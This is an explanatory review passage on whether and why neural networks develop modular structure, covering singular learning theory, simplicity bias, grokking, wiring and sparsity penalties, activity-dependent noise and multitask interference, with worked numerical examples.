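The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of probability over all weights and updates it on each of n examples. If L is the average loss per example, measured as a negative log-likelihood, the update multiplies the probability of a weight setting by e^(−nL). Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly affect this factor, so the region around a minimum counts in full out to a height of about 1/n, where its volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore proportional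 to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

and the learner favours the region where F is lowest. The formula is half the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, with the number of parameters replaced by 2λ.

Suppose two solutions have equal loss, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 12, and there are n = 1,000,000 examples. The first is then n², or 10¹², times as probable as the second. But the second becomes more probable if its loss per example is lower by more than 2 × log(1,000,000)/1,000,000, which is about 0.00003. A lower λ therefore determines which solution is more probable only when their losses are almost equal.

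Curvature and λ may also fail to distinguish solutions with equal loss. In the noiseless thermometer network, every solution has the same curvature and the same λ of ½, so neither favours the robust one. The agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* makes the theory a plausible guide to which functions training finds. But SGD isn't a Bayesian learner, and the theory doesn't guarantee which weights training reaches among those that compute the same function.

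### Separate modules and free directions

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a reason why modular weights might have a low λ. A free direction is a change to the weights that doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data. Moving along one free direction can stop another from being free. With the loss w₁²w₂², starting from (0, 0), changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The zero-loss set is a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1. If neither weight affected the loss, the zero-loss set would be the whole plane and the count would be 0.

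Free directions in two modules that never interact can't obstruct each other in this way, because changes in one module don't affect the other. The freedom of the two modules therefore adds up. When modules do interact, some of that freedom may be lost. If a node in the first module sends a signal to the second, changes inside the first are certain to preserve the second's freedom only if they keep that signal constant. Each additional node that sends a signal between the modules adds another constraint, so weakly connected modules should, other things being equal, have more free directions and a lower λ.

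The freedom a connection removes depends on the logarithm of its strength. If we treat loss differences below ε as noise, we can ignore any connection weaker than √ε, since its effect on the loss is of the order of its strength squared. With ε = 0.0001, this threshold is 0.01, so a connection of strength 1 is 100 times the threshold and one of strength 0.1 is 10 times. Since log 100 is twice log 10, two connections of strength 0.1 remove as much freedom as one of strength 1. In a version of Q that adds up absolute weights, the strong connection would count five times as much as the two weak ones together.

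This is the most direct argument that implicit bias favours modularity, but Bushnaq and colleagues present it as heuristic. Their calculation holds the weights between the modules fixed. Moving those weights could open further free directions, and the calculation doesn't determine how many there are in a mixed network. They write that they can't confidently conclude that better-separated networks reliably have lower counts, though they know of no compelling reason for mixed networks to have an advantage. A task may also have no modular solution with low loss, or far more mixed solutions than modular ones.

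Some of the degeneracy they identify depends on how many dimensions a layer's activity spans, not on whether each variable has its own node. For example, if a layer has 100 nodes but its activity on the training data varies in only 20 dimensions, and the next layer also has 100 nodes, then 80 × 100 = 8,000 weights are free. In the retina task, a pair of nodes that computes a and b spans two dimensions, and so does a pair that computes a + b and a − b. A bias toward this kind of degeneracy would favor networks that pass on few variables, and could therefore produce modules that exist as directions in the activity and that measures based on individual nodes would miss.

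### Shorter codes for compositional mappings

Simplicity can also mean a short description. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete message about the data, counting both the bits that describe the model and the bits that correct its errors. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this principle to singular learning theory by proving that neural networks have a two-part code of this kind whose excess length, for large datasets, depends on the local learning coefficient.

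Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, argue that compositional mappings are the simplest one-to-one mappings and that gradient training usually favours simple ones. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the details. Suppose that objects have m attributes with v possible values each, and that a network represents each object by m symbols. There are v^m objects, and so (v^m)! ways to give each object its own code. In a compositional code, each symbol stands for one attribute. There are m! ways to match symbols to attributes and v! ways to choose a vocabulary for each attribute, so there are m! × (v!)^m compositional codes.

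With three attributes of ten values each, specifying one code among all possible one-to-one codes takes about 8,500 bits, while specifying one among only the compositional codes takes 68. A typical code needs nearly all 8,500 bits because it is a list of a thousand unrelated entries, whereas a compositional code reuses the same few rules.

Ren tested whether shorter codes are also easier to learn, using four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. Each object gets a two-bit label, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible labellings. Eight are compositional, for example with the first bit for colour and the second for shape. Sixteen are "holistic", meaning that every object has its own label but the bits don't line up with the attributes. Four are degenerate and give all objects the same label. Ren trained the same network from the same starting weights on each labelling. The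 network learned compositional labellings faster than holistic ones, and degenerate ones fastest. Ren's explanation is that in a compositional labelling, an update that teaches the network the colour bit of the blue box also helps it with the blue circle, while in a holistic labelling, updates from different objects more often conflict.

This is good evidence that compositional tasks are easy to learn. It is weaker evidence about which solution training finds for a given task, because each of the 256 runs had different correct answers. When the data fix every object's label, all perfect networks compute the same labelling, and a compositional output that is learned quickly can still come from nodes that mix colour with shape. The argument is stronger for hidden layers, where the loss doesn't specify a representation. Even there, it predicts a simple relation between attributes and activity,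 which is closer to functional modularity than to separate groups of connections.

### Shortcuts are simple too

The degenerate labellings are even simpler than the compositional ones, and training avoids them only because they get training examples wrong. Training can therefore select a solution that is too simple if it fits all the training data. Suppose that in the retina task an object on the left always comes with one on the right. The simplest function with perfect training accuracy then uses only the left half of the input, and it fails when the halves disagree.

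Researchers call such solutions shortcuts. Earlier work had used the preference for simple functions to explain good held-out accuracy. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that the same preference also makes networks rely on shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when training will take the shortcut. In their theory, the learner minimises

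(bits to describe the model) + N × (excess bits per example)

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose that a shortcut costs 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits on each example, while a robust model costs 1,100 bits and wastes none. The shortcut gives the shorter message until N reaches 1,000/0.2 = 5,000, and above that the robust model does.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape was the robust one. In some runs, the images also had a small watermark, which was a very accurate clue within the training environments but required the network to memorise many patterns. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In the watermark runs, they used shape at intermediate amounts of data and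 switched to the watermark with more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

So the same bias can help or harm OOD accuracy, depending on whether the robust solution is the simplest adequate one for that amount of data. The data also affects what counts as simple. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that language models can lean towards either a hierarchical or a linear rule of English grammar, and that the characteristics of the training text determine which.

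The simplest solution also doesn't always perform best. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks on neuroscience tasks with a penalty for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of normally trained networks. The penalty pushed the networks towards unusual solutions, some of which performed better in difficult or OOD conditions.

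### Linear networks that never separate the parts

Most of these accounts predict tendencies, but for deep linear networks it is possible to calculate the whole course of training. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) show that gradient descent never separates the parts of the task by itself in these networks. Each node passes on a weighted sum of its inputs without applying any further function, so the network can only compute a linear map. However, its layers interact during training in ways that a single layer's weights don't.

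In the simplest version of Jarvis and colleagues' task, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The network receives three inputs of ±1 for these features, plus a position code of eight inputs, one per object, of which exactly one is on. It has to produce turns, which depend only on the features, and an action unique to each object. It could work out the turns from the features alone, which Jarvis and colleagues call a systematic mapping, or it could use the position code or a mixture of the two, with the same training loss.

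Training from small random weights strengthens a few fixed patterns of connection between inputs and outputs, called modes. The strength π of each mode at time t is

π(t) = (s/d) / [1 − (1 − s/(dπ₀)) e^(−2st/τ)]

where π₀ is its starting strength, s measures how strongly the mode's input pattern goes together with its output pattern, d measures how much the input pattern varies, and τ sets the time scale. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from π₀ up to s/d, and modes with larger s rise sooner.

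In the training data, each feature coincides perfectly with a particular set of positions, so the only modes that produce the turns link them to both the features and the position code. The network can't strengthen the useful link, to the features, without also strengthening the link to the position code. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this happens for every dataset in their family, whatever the number of features or the strength of the position code. A network with separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output still fails, because both layers receive all the inputs. Only a network that also separates the inputs, with one pathway from features to turns and another from positions to unique actions, learns a systematic mapping. If any position information gets into the first pathway, the benefit disappears.

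This standard is strict because it requires that the turns not depend on the position code at all. When training starts from very small weights, the unpartitioned network ends at the map with the smallest sum of squares that fits the data. With eight objects and one position code of strength 1, that map takes 8/9 of each turn from the feature and 1/9 from the position. If a familiar object appears in a ninth position unused in training, the feature alone supplies 8/9 of the correct value, and the turn still goes the right way. If the position code is four times as strong, the feature's share falls to 1/3, which leaves less margin for error. A network can therefore fail to be systematic in this sense and still do well on some new inputs.

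Jarvis and colleagues also tried a nonlinear image network on rows of three handwritten digits, with each row read as a number from 0 to 999. The network classified each digit separately (30 outputs) and the whole number (1,000 outputs). When both tasks shared all layers, the digit outputs generalised poorly. When each task had its own layers, with half the filters each, the digit outputs reached almost zero error on new images. This shows that modularity can help held-out accuracy, but the experimenters built in the split, and nothing in the results suggests that the shared network was close to splitting on its own.

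Gradient training may even favour shared pathways over separate modules. *The Neural Race Reduction* analyses linear networks with gates that switch pathways on and off, and describes learning as a race between pathways, with an implicit bias towards shared representations. A pathway that serves several tasks gets updates from all of them, so it can reduce the loss before more specialised pathways have developed. Sharing can help a network transfer what it learned between tasks, but it works against forming a separate module for each task.

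### Changes after perfect training accuracy

A network's solution can also change long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data. The best-known cases are small networks that learn arithmetic tables, such as addition modulo a prime number (where the count restarts from zero on reaching the prime). The network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest. At first it memorises, getting every training entry right but doing poorly on the others. Thousands of steps later, in what researchers call grokking, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%, often quite suddenly.

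Grokking is consistent with the rule that a network with zero gradient doesn't change, because the memorising solution and the later, generalising one have equal training accuracy but unequal training loss. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest score, while the usual loss keeps falling as the correct answer's lead grows. Most grokking experiments also add a penalty on large weights. The gradient can therefore still move the network from one solution to the other.

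Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by comparing the size of the weights each solution needs. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, whereas a circuit that computes the sum handles all of them with the same weights. Above a certain number of examples, the general circuit can therefore give equally confident answers with smaller weights, and the penalty favours it. The delay occurs because the general circuit develops more slowly. The theory correctly predicted that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if training continues on a much smaller set of examples. Remnants of the earlier phase may survive even in a successful network. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network trained on modular addition can have parts whose removal improves its loss, perhaps because training hasn't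 fully converged.

Grokking, often described as the moment when a network starts to generalise, is measured on held-out data rather than OOD data, because the test entries are a random sample of the same table as the training entries. The efficient circuit also does not have to be modular. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which depends on the size of the weights and not on which nodes they connect. Rotating the coordinates of a weight matrix does not change this sum.

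## Connection costs, sparsity penalties and noise

Training can favour modular networks if mixed networks have a higher training loss. A designer can arrange this by adding a penalty to the loss, or by adding noise that harms mixed networks more. Either way, the pressure towards modularity acts at every training step, whether or not modularity turns out to be useful on later data. The usual penalty on squared weights does not favour modular networks, but several other penalties do.

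### A price on wiring in evolving networks

Nerve fibres use energy and take up space, and neuroscientists have long suspected that brains are modular partly because modules need less wiring. Clune and colleagues tested this idea by comparing their performance-only runs on the retina task with 50 runs in which a network's chance of leaving copies also depended on its wiring cost, the sum of the squared lengths of its connections. The algorithm applied this cost only a quarter of the time. Each run kept 1,000 networks, and the target was "left AND right" throughout.

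| | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one perfect left-object node and one perfect right-object node | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The connection cost did not lower performance. Runs with the cost reached perfect scores more often, which may be because networks with less wiring have fewer weights to get right. Perfect networks exist at many levels of modularity, but those with the least wiring are modular, so selecting for less wiring moves a population towards modular solutions.

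When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but connections carried no penalty, the networks neither lost connections overall nor became modular. Penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length. The penalty still produced modularity when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the eight inputs (median Q was then 0.35), so the effect did not depend on the left pixels lying next to each other.

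The modular networks also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took networks with perfect scores from both kinds of run and changed the target from "left AND right" to "left OR right". Networks from the runs with a wiring cost needed a median of 3 generations to reach a perfect score again, and the others needed 65. When the target changed from OR to AND, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Part of this gap may come from the wiring cost, which still applied after the switch to the networks that had evolved under it.

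Faster adaptation can't explain why these networks became modular, because their target never changed while they evolved. Selection favored low connection costs, and modularity arose as a by-product. In a summary for journalists, Clune and colleagues write that "adaptation is a consequence of modularity, not its main cause". They allow that selection for adaptability could increase modularity further once some exists.

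A high Q doesn't always reflect the structure of the task. In another experiment, the task was to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A connection cost raised Q there too, though to a lower level than on the retina task. Networks with low connection costs tend to have a higher Q even when their weights are random. The perfect left and right detectors are therefore better evidence of functional modules than the rise in Q. In later simulations in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016), a connection cost also produced hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules.

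### Penalties on weights in gradient training

Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of connections, because the count changes in jumps and so has no useful slope. The common substitute is the L1 penalty, λΣ|w|, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The L2 penalty, λΣw², adds up their squares. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a simple case, mixing two numbers across nodes increases the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty. Suppose a layer has to pass on two numbers, a and b. If one node carries a and the other carries b, the incoming weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the nodes carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead, all four weights have a size of about 0.71. The squares, which L2 penalizes, add up to 2 in both cases, but the absolute values, which L1 penalizes, add up to 2 in the separated layer and 2.83 in the mixed one.

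L1 also produces exact zeros. It pulls a weight toward zero with constant strength λ, whereas the pull of L2 is 2λw, which shrinks with the weight. If the error contributes ½(w − 0.1)² to the loss and λ = 0.2, the best weight is 0 under L1 but 0.071 under L2, so the connection remains under L2.

A sparse network can still be non-modular if its connections run between groups. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) therefore introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each node a position and multiplies each weight's L1 penalty by the length of its connection. Every 200 steps in most of their experiments, they also swapped pairs of nodes within a layer when doing so shortened the wiring. These swaps don't change the network's function, but gradient descent can't make them, and without them training sometimes got stuck with long connections.

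In one test, a network with four inputs had to compute two formulas, each using a different pair of inputs. Training with the length penalty and swaps split the network into two parallel modules. On a regression problem where Liu and colleagues compared the methods, L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules. The method reduced accuracy only slightly on some tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On two other formulas the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, though from a very low level. All the experiments were small enough to run on a laptop processor, most of them in minutes.

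Modular wiring doesn't always let someone remove one ability and keep the rest. A network trained in this way on addition modulo 59 developed three separate branches, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues interpret the branches as voters whose combined output gives the answer.

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the same method to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. The networks had 400 hidden neurons on a grid and learned 20 small cognitive tasks built from shared subtasks. With the length penalty, neurons that served similar tasks ended up close together. With plain L1 or no penalty, their positions were no more orderly than in a random shuffle. Results were similar on a set of 84 harder tasks. Earlier work had already found clusters of neurons with similar functions in such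 networks without a length penalty, so the penalty's clearest contribution is to put each cluster in one place and connect it locally.

### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can act like a penalty without anyone writing a new term into the loss. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input:

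y = (f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃), f₄(x₄))

The inputs varied independently, and the network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 nodes. The nodes used leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. During training, each hidden node's activity h received random noise with mean zero and variance σ²|h|^α, with σ = 0.1. With α = 0 the noise is additive and has the same variance at every node. With α = 1 its variance is proportional to |h|, as in the Poisson statistics of some real neurons. With α = 2 the noise is multiplicative, and its standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

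Qian and colleagues looked for modules by grouping the nodes of each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. Networks trained without noise or with additive noise stayed mixed. In networks trained with α = 1 or α = 2, the connections separated into four channels, one per function. Stronger multiplicative noise separated the channels more clearly but also raised the test error.

The reason additive noise fails can be worked out for a network with one hidden layer. Noise ηⱼ at hidden node j moves output k by wₖⱼηⱼ, where wₖⱼ is the weight between them. The noise values are independent and average zero, so their cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared error rises by

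ΔL = σ² Σₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

With α = 0, the last factor is 1, leaving σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is an L2 penalty. Replacing the hidden activity h with a rotated version Rh, and the next weight matrix W with WRᵀ, leaves the output unchanged, because WRᵀRh = Wh. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged, because tr(WRᵀRWᵀ) = tr(WWᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Mixing the channels therefore does not increase the penalty.

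With α = 2, each node's contribution also depends on its squared activity. In a linear network, this still makes no difference in the example with a and b. If a and b are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the added error is 2σ² either way. When Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with this noise to copy its four inputs, its connections stayed dense and mixed.

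One difference with ReLU is that its nodes can't output negative numbers, so a single node that passes on a whole signal needs a bias large enough to raise the signal's lowest value to zero. If a and b vary evenly between −1 and 1, a node that carries a needs a bias of 1, and its average squared activity is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A node that carries (a + b)/√2 needs a bias of √2, because a and b can both be at their lowest, and its average squared activity is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. Under multiplicative noise, the penalty depends on average squared activity, so mixing raises it by 75%. With α = 1, it depends on average activity instead, which mixing raises from 1 to 1.41.

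This example doesn't prove that ReLU networks separate their channels, because a network can also use two nodes per signal, one for positive values and one for negative values, and then mixing again adds no penalty at α = 2. Qian and colleagues derive the form of the penalty but give only an approximate argument for the nonlinear case, so the main evidence that the penalty separates channels comes from their simulations.

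They also turned the formula into a penalty that works without noise. This weighted-activity penalty, as they call it, sums wₖⱼ²hⱼ² over all connections and layers. It produced the same four channels. A penalty on activity alone also separated them, but it left some nodes permanently inactive. The weighted version largely avoids this, because an active node adds almost nothing to the penalty when its outgoing connections are weak. The L2 penalty, as predicted, left the channels mixed. L1 made the network so sparse that the clustering measure became unstable.

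Dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen nodes at each step, resembles multiplicative noise because its errors also grow with a node's activity. If a node with activity h is switched off with probability p, its error is −h with that probability and zero otherwise, so the average squared error is ph². With p = 0.05, dropout produced modular connections in the four-function task.

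Under the weighted-activity penalty, networks with tanh or sigmoid nodes were less modular than networks with ReLU. Both functions level off for large inputs, which weakens the pressure, and tanh is almost linear for small ones. The difference fits the contrast Saha and colleagues found between tanh and softplus networks, since softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

Qian and colleagues tested tasks that require channels to interact, blending either two of the four inputs before the functions or two of the outputs after them. With the penalty, the network blended channels only in the first or last layer and kept four separate channels elsewhere. The penalty can therefore produce a partial decomposition when a full one isn't possible.

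### How much data the separation needs

The channels separated only with enough training examples. When Qian and colleagues varied the number of independent inputs D, the number of examples needed for D modules to appear grew exponentially with D.

Their explanation is that a network has to learn which inputs do not affect an output. It can learn this only where several examples lie close enough together to compare the effects of small changes in each input. If getting examples that close requires dividing each input's range into ten intervals, four inputs give 10⁴ regions and eight give 10⁸, and the number of examples each region needs grows with D. A learner constrained from the start to make each output depend on a single input would need only enough data to learn a one-input function. The penalty favors the modular solution but doesn't impose that constraint.

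The estimate assumes evenly spread inputs and a learner that can fit any function, so it doesn't transfer directly to language or images. It still suggests that a suitable penalty may have little effect on rarely seen combinations of many factors. Qian and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate test by building the channels into the network before training.

### L1 penalties and several arithmetic rules

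Each of the four functions had its own inputs, which makes them easy to separate. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) used tasks that share their inputs. The network received two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and had to output the results of five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU nodes, and each rule had its own block of outputs.

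After training, they set each weight to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they kept the most important weights in every layer, about a quarter of them or fewer if many had no effect, and removed the rest. These subnetworks still did well on their own rule and worse on the others.

They also computed a score M for each layer. For every important weight, let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of its influence that go to the five rules. The weight's score is

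z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

which is 1 if it affects a single rule, 0.375 if it affects two rules equally and 0 if it affects all five equally. M is the average of z, with more influential weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median M after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. A weak L1 penalty raised the second and third values to 0.44 and 0.48. With a penalty five times as strong, M in the third layer reached 0.88, while the first layer stayed much less specialised. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers compute features that several rules need. The third layer's high score is less surprising given that it feeds the separate output blocks that the experimenters assigned to the rules.

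L2 did worse than L1, with larger and less accurate subnetworks and lower M in the deeper layers. This agrees with the calculation about exact zeros, but the comparison used the same coefficient for both penalties. For a weight of 0.05, the L1 term is twenty times as large as the L2 term, so part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty.

Shi and colleagues got the most direct evidence of decomposability by reusing the parts. They fed the output of the addition subnetwork, rounded to ones and zeros, into the multiplication subnetwork together with a, which computed a(a + b) without retraining. Computing the same result as a² + ab also worked. Both methods worked to some degree even in networks trained without a penalty, so the penalty wasn't necessary for reuse, though it made the parts much smaller. In every case the experimenters knew the rules and had labelled the outputs.

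### Penalties on irregular activity

Other researchers have tried to correct the disorder that Kumar and colleagues found in gradient-trained picture networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network, a "unified factored organizer" or UFO, alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here its input is the main network's hidden activity. The main network's loss is

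task error + λ × reconstruction error

so it has a reason to make its activity easy to compress. The method rescales the activity first, so that the main network can't lower the reconstruction error just by shrinking everything. The UFO itself trains only on the examples it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would gradually learn to accommodate the irregular activity it is supposed to discourage.

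On the butterfly picture, successful runs produced more symmetric hidden patterns than ordinary gradient training did. The results varied with the starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Sheppard and colleagues then tested small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. They measured how many training steps the networks took to grok, defined as reaching 99% accuracy on held-out problems.

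With weight decay, the median number of steps to grok fell from 98,000 to 8,000 in the best version, 12.25 times faster, and all eight runs succeeded. Without weight decay, it fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, about 114 times faster, but two of the eight runs did not grok within four million steps. Another version without weight decay succeeded in only one run of eight. A random, fixed autoencoder gave speed-ups of up to about three times, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on training the UFO. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the extra computation for the UFO.

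These results show that gradient descent can reach more regular representations when the loss rewards them, so the disorder in the skull network is avoidable. They don't show that the regular networks are modular, because Sheppard and colleagues did not measure structural or functional modularity. A layer that mixes two variables can also be as compressible as one that separates them, because an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck could in principle reconstruct a layer that carries a + b and a − b just as accurately as one that carries a and b.

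### Weight decay, dropout and rounding in large training runs

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, is the most common of the pressures described above in large-scale training. Sheppard and colleagues describe penalties on representations as far less common, and call their own weight decay setting of 0.03 high for practical use. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, so there is little reason to expect it to produce modules by itself.

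Dropout looks more promising in the toy experiments, but the largest language models don't use it. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models are usually trained on each text only once and so overfit very little. In their experiments, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, training without dropout improved performance on tests of language modelling, grammar, question answering and inference. Models trained without dropout were also easier to edit with one gradient-based method and just as easy to edit with another method. If dropout made language models much more modular, one might expect the models trained without it to be harder to edit, although success at editing is only an indirect sign of modularity.

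Finite precision is a less obvious source of noise. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the rounding error grows with the size of the number, as multiplicative noise does. In the 16-bit format bfloat16 the error is at most about 0.4% of the value, while the noise in the simulations by Qian and colleagues had a standard deviation of 10%. Since the added error depends on the square of the noise level, the pressure from rounding would be at least 600 times weaker. An 8-bit format that keeps three fraction bits can have an error of about 6%, much closer to the simulated level. But a given number normally rounds the same way every time, and rounding errors at different nodes needn't be independent, so the result for random noise may not carry over.

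## Interference between tasks trained together

Training on several tasks might produce modules without any added penalty or noise, because tasks that use the same neurons or weights can interfere with each other. Interference in processing occurs when the codes for two tasks conflict on a single input and make the network's answer worse. Interference in learning occurs when an update that improves one task makes the network worse at another. Interference in processing directly raises the training loss, but interference in learning may not affect the loss of the finished network.

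### Codes that collide on one input

Suppose a layer has to pass on two independent numbers, a and b, each with mean zero and variance 1, but has only one node. If the node carries a + b, the next layer can't recover a and b separately. Its best linear estimate of a is (a + b)/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/2. This error is part of the training loss, so gradient descent tends to reduce it if a second node is available.

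Two nodes that carry a + b and a − b also remove the error, so the second node doesn't have to be reserved for b. Collisions in processing therefore favour codes that lie in separate directions of activity, but those directions need not line up with separate neurons.

Tasks that never occur together don't interfere with each other. If b is zero whenever the network has to output a, the single node carries a exactly. A network that receives a signal indicating the current task can use the same neurons for both tasks without losing accuracy.

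### The effect of one task's update on another

Let L_A and L_B be the losses on two tasks. A gradient step on task A changes the weights by Δθ = −η∇L_A. For a small step, the change in task B's loss is its gradient times this change in the weights:

ΔL_B ≈ ∇L_B · Δθ = −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product of the two tasks' gradients multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds the products. A step on task A also helps task B if the dot product is positive, and harms it if the dot product is negative. If the tasks use disjoint sets of weights, at least one of the two entries for each weight is zero, so the dot product is zero. Task B's loss then stays exactly the same, because it doesn't depend on any weight that changed.

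In a simple example, tasks A and B share a single weight w that starts at 0, with L_A = (w − 1)², L_B = (w − 1.5)² and η = 0.1. The gradients are −2 and −3, so the formula gives a predicted change in L_B of −0.6. A gradient step on task A moves w to 0.2, and L_B falls from 2.25 to 1.69. If the best weight for task B is instead −1, then L_B = (w + 1)², the predicted change is +0.4, and the same step raises L_B from 1 to 1.44. Giving each task its own weight would prevent this harm, but it would also remove the benefit in the first case.

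Sharing can also help early in training and do harm later. If two tasks share a weight whose best value is 1 for one task and 1.5 for the other, the weight ends up at 1.25, where the summed loss is 0.125. With a separate weight for each task, the loss would reach zero.

Disjoint weights aren't the only protection. Let the last layer of a network compute Wh, where h is the hidden activity, and let e be the difference between this output and the target. For the squared error on one example from each task, the dot product of the gradients for W is

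4 (e_A · e_B)(h_A · h_B)

The interference is zero whenever the two activity patterns are orthogonal (at right angles). The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both neurons are active in both tasks, so in this layer separate directions prevent interference just as well as separate neurons do.

### Joint training reduces the summed loss

Designers often train a network on all its tasks at once, mixing their examples. Gradient descent then works on L_A + L_B, and one small step lowers this sum by about

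η|∇L_A + ∇L_B|² = η(|∇L_A|² + |∇L_B|² + 2∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If both gradients have length 1, the sum of the two losses falls by 4η when the gradients point the same way, by 2η when they are at right angles and not at all when they are opposite. So interference slows training, and it can also add noise if batches contain different tasks. At the compromise value of 1.25, a batch from task A moves the weight to 1.20 and a following batch from task B moves it to 1.26, so the weight never settles.

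Speed and noise affect the path of training, so they may affect which of several equally good solutions it reaches. But they don't make a mixed solution worse once training has found it. When a mixed network matches every target of both tasks exactly, both gradients are zero, so neither task causes further updates that could harm the other. Interference does lasting harm only if no available solution suits both tasks, as with the single weight.

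The relative weight of the tasks in the summed loss can also affect how a network divides its parts among the tasks, as it did in the sparse multitask networks of Shi and colleagues.

In an online discussion of the AI Safety Camp project, one participant suggested a more general reason to expect modules. Training n networks of size N/n should take less computation or data than training one network of size N, because the number of possible weight settings grows exponentially with size. If a task splits into independent parts, a modular solution might therefore be easier to find. The reply was that gradient descent uses only the joint loss rather than training n separate networks, so it may change a working module when another fails.

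Whether this happens depends on how the network combines the modules' outputs. Suppose one module multiplies its input by u and another multiplies its input by v, the correct value of both is 1, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. If the network adds the two outputs, the loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)², and training leaves a correct module unchanged. If the network multiplies them, the loss is (uv − 1)². Starting from u = 1 and v = 0.5 with learning rate η = 0.1, the first step moves u to 1.05 although it was already correct, and training ends at about u = 1.2 and v = 0.84, where the product is correct but neither factor is.

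A designer could avoid this by also grading the parts. Someone in the same discussion gave the example of a network that adds two handwritten digits and is also scored on recognising each one. The participant who had raised the objection still thought another version of the original idea might be right. As networks grow, the interactions between weights might become so hard to tune that training can only find solutions with most of them near zero. If so, the small networks of 2005 should show little modularity and modern ones much more.

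### Recurrent networks trained on 20 tasks

The best-studied multitask networks are recurrent ones that learn simplified versions of laboratory tasks used with animals. Neuroscientists introduced a set of 20 such tasks in 2019. The network receives the directions of stimuli on one or two input channels, a signal for when to respond, and an input that identifies the current task. It may have to point towards a stimulus, point away from it, pick the stronger of two stimuli, or do one of these after a delay. Some tasks require it to use one channel and ignore the other.

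In the original experiments, a network of 256 softplus neurons learned all 20 tasks in random order. Its neurons formed about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of the tasks. One cluster specialised in pointing away from stimuli, and another was active in both immediate and delayed comparisons. When the experimenters disabled one group of neurons, the network could no longer decide from channel 1 while ignoring channel 2, but it still performed the other tasks they tested. Disabling a different group impaired performance on every decision task.

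The clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks share, not to whole tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes a similar organisation in how such networks' activity changes over time. Its networks developed specialised building blocks for subtasks such as memory and categorisation, and often reused them across tasks.

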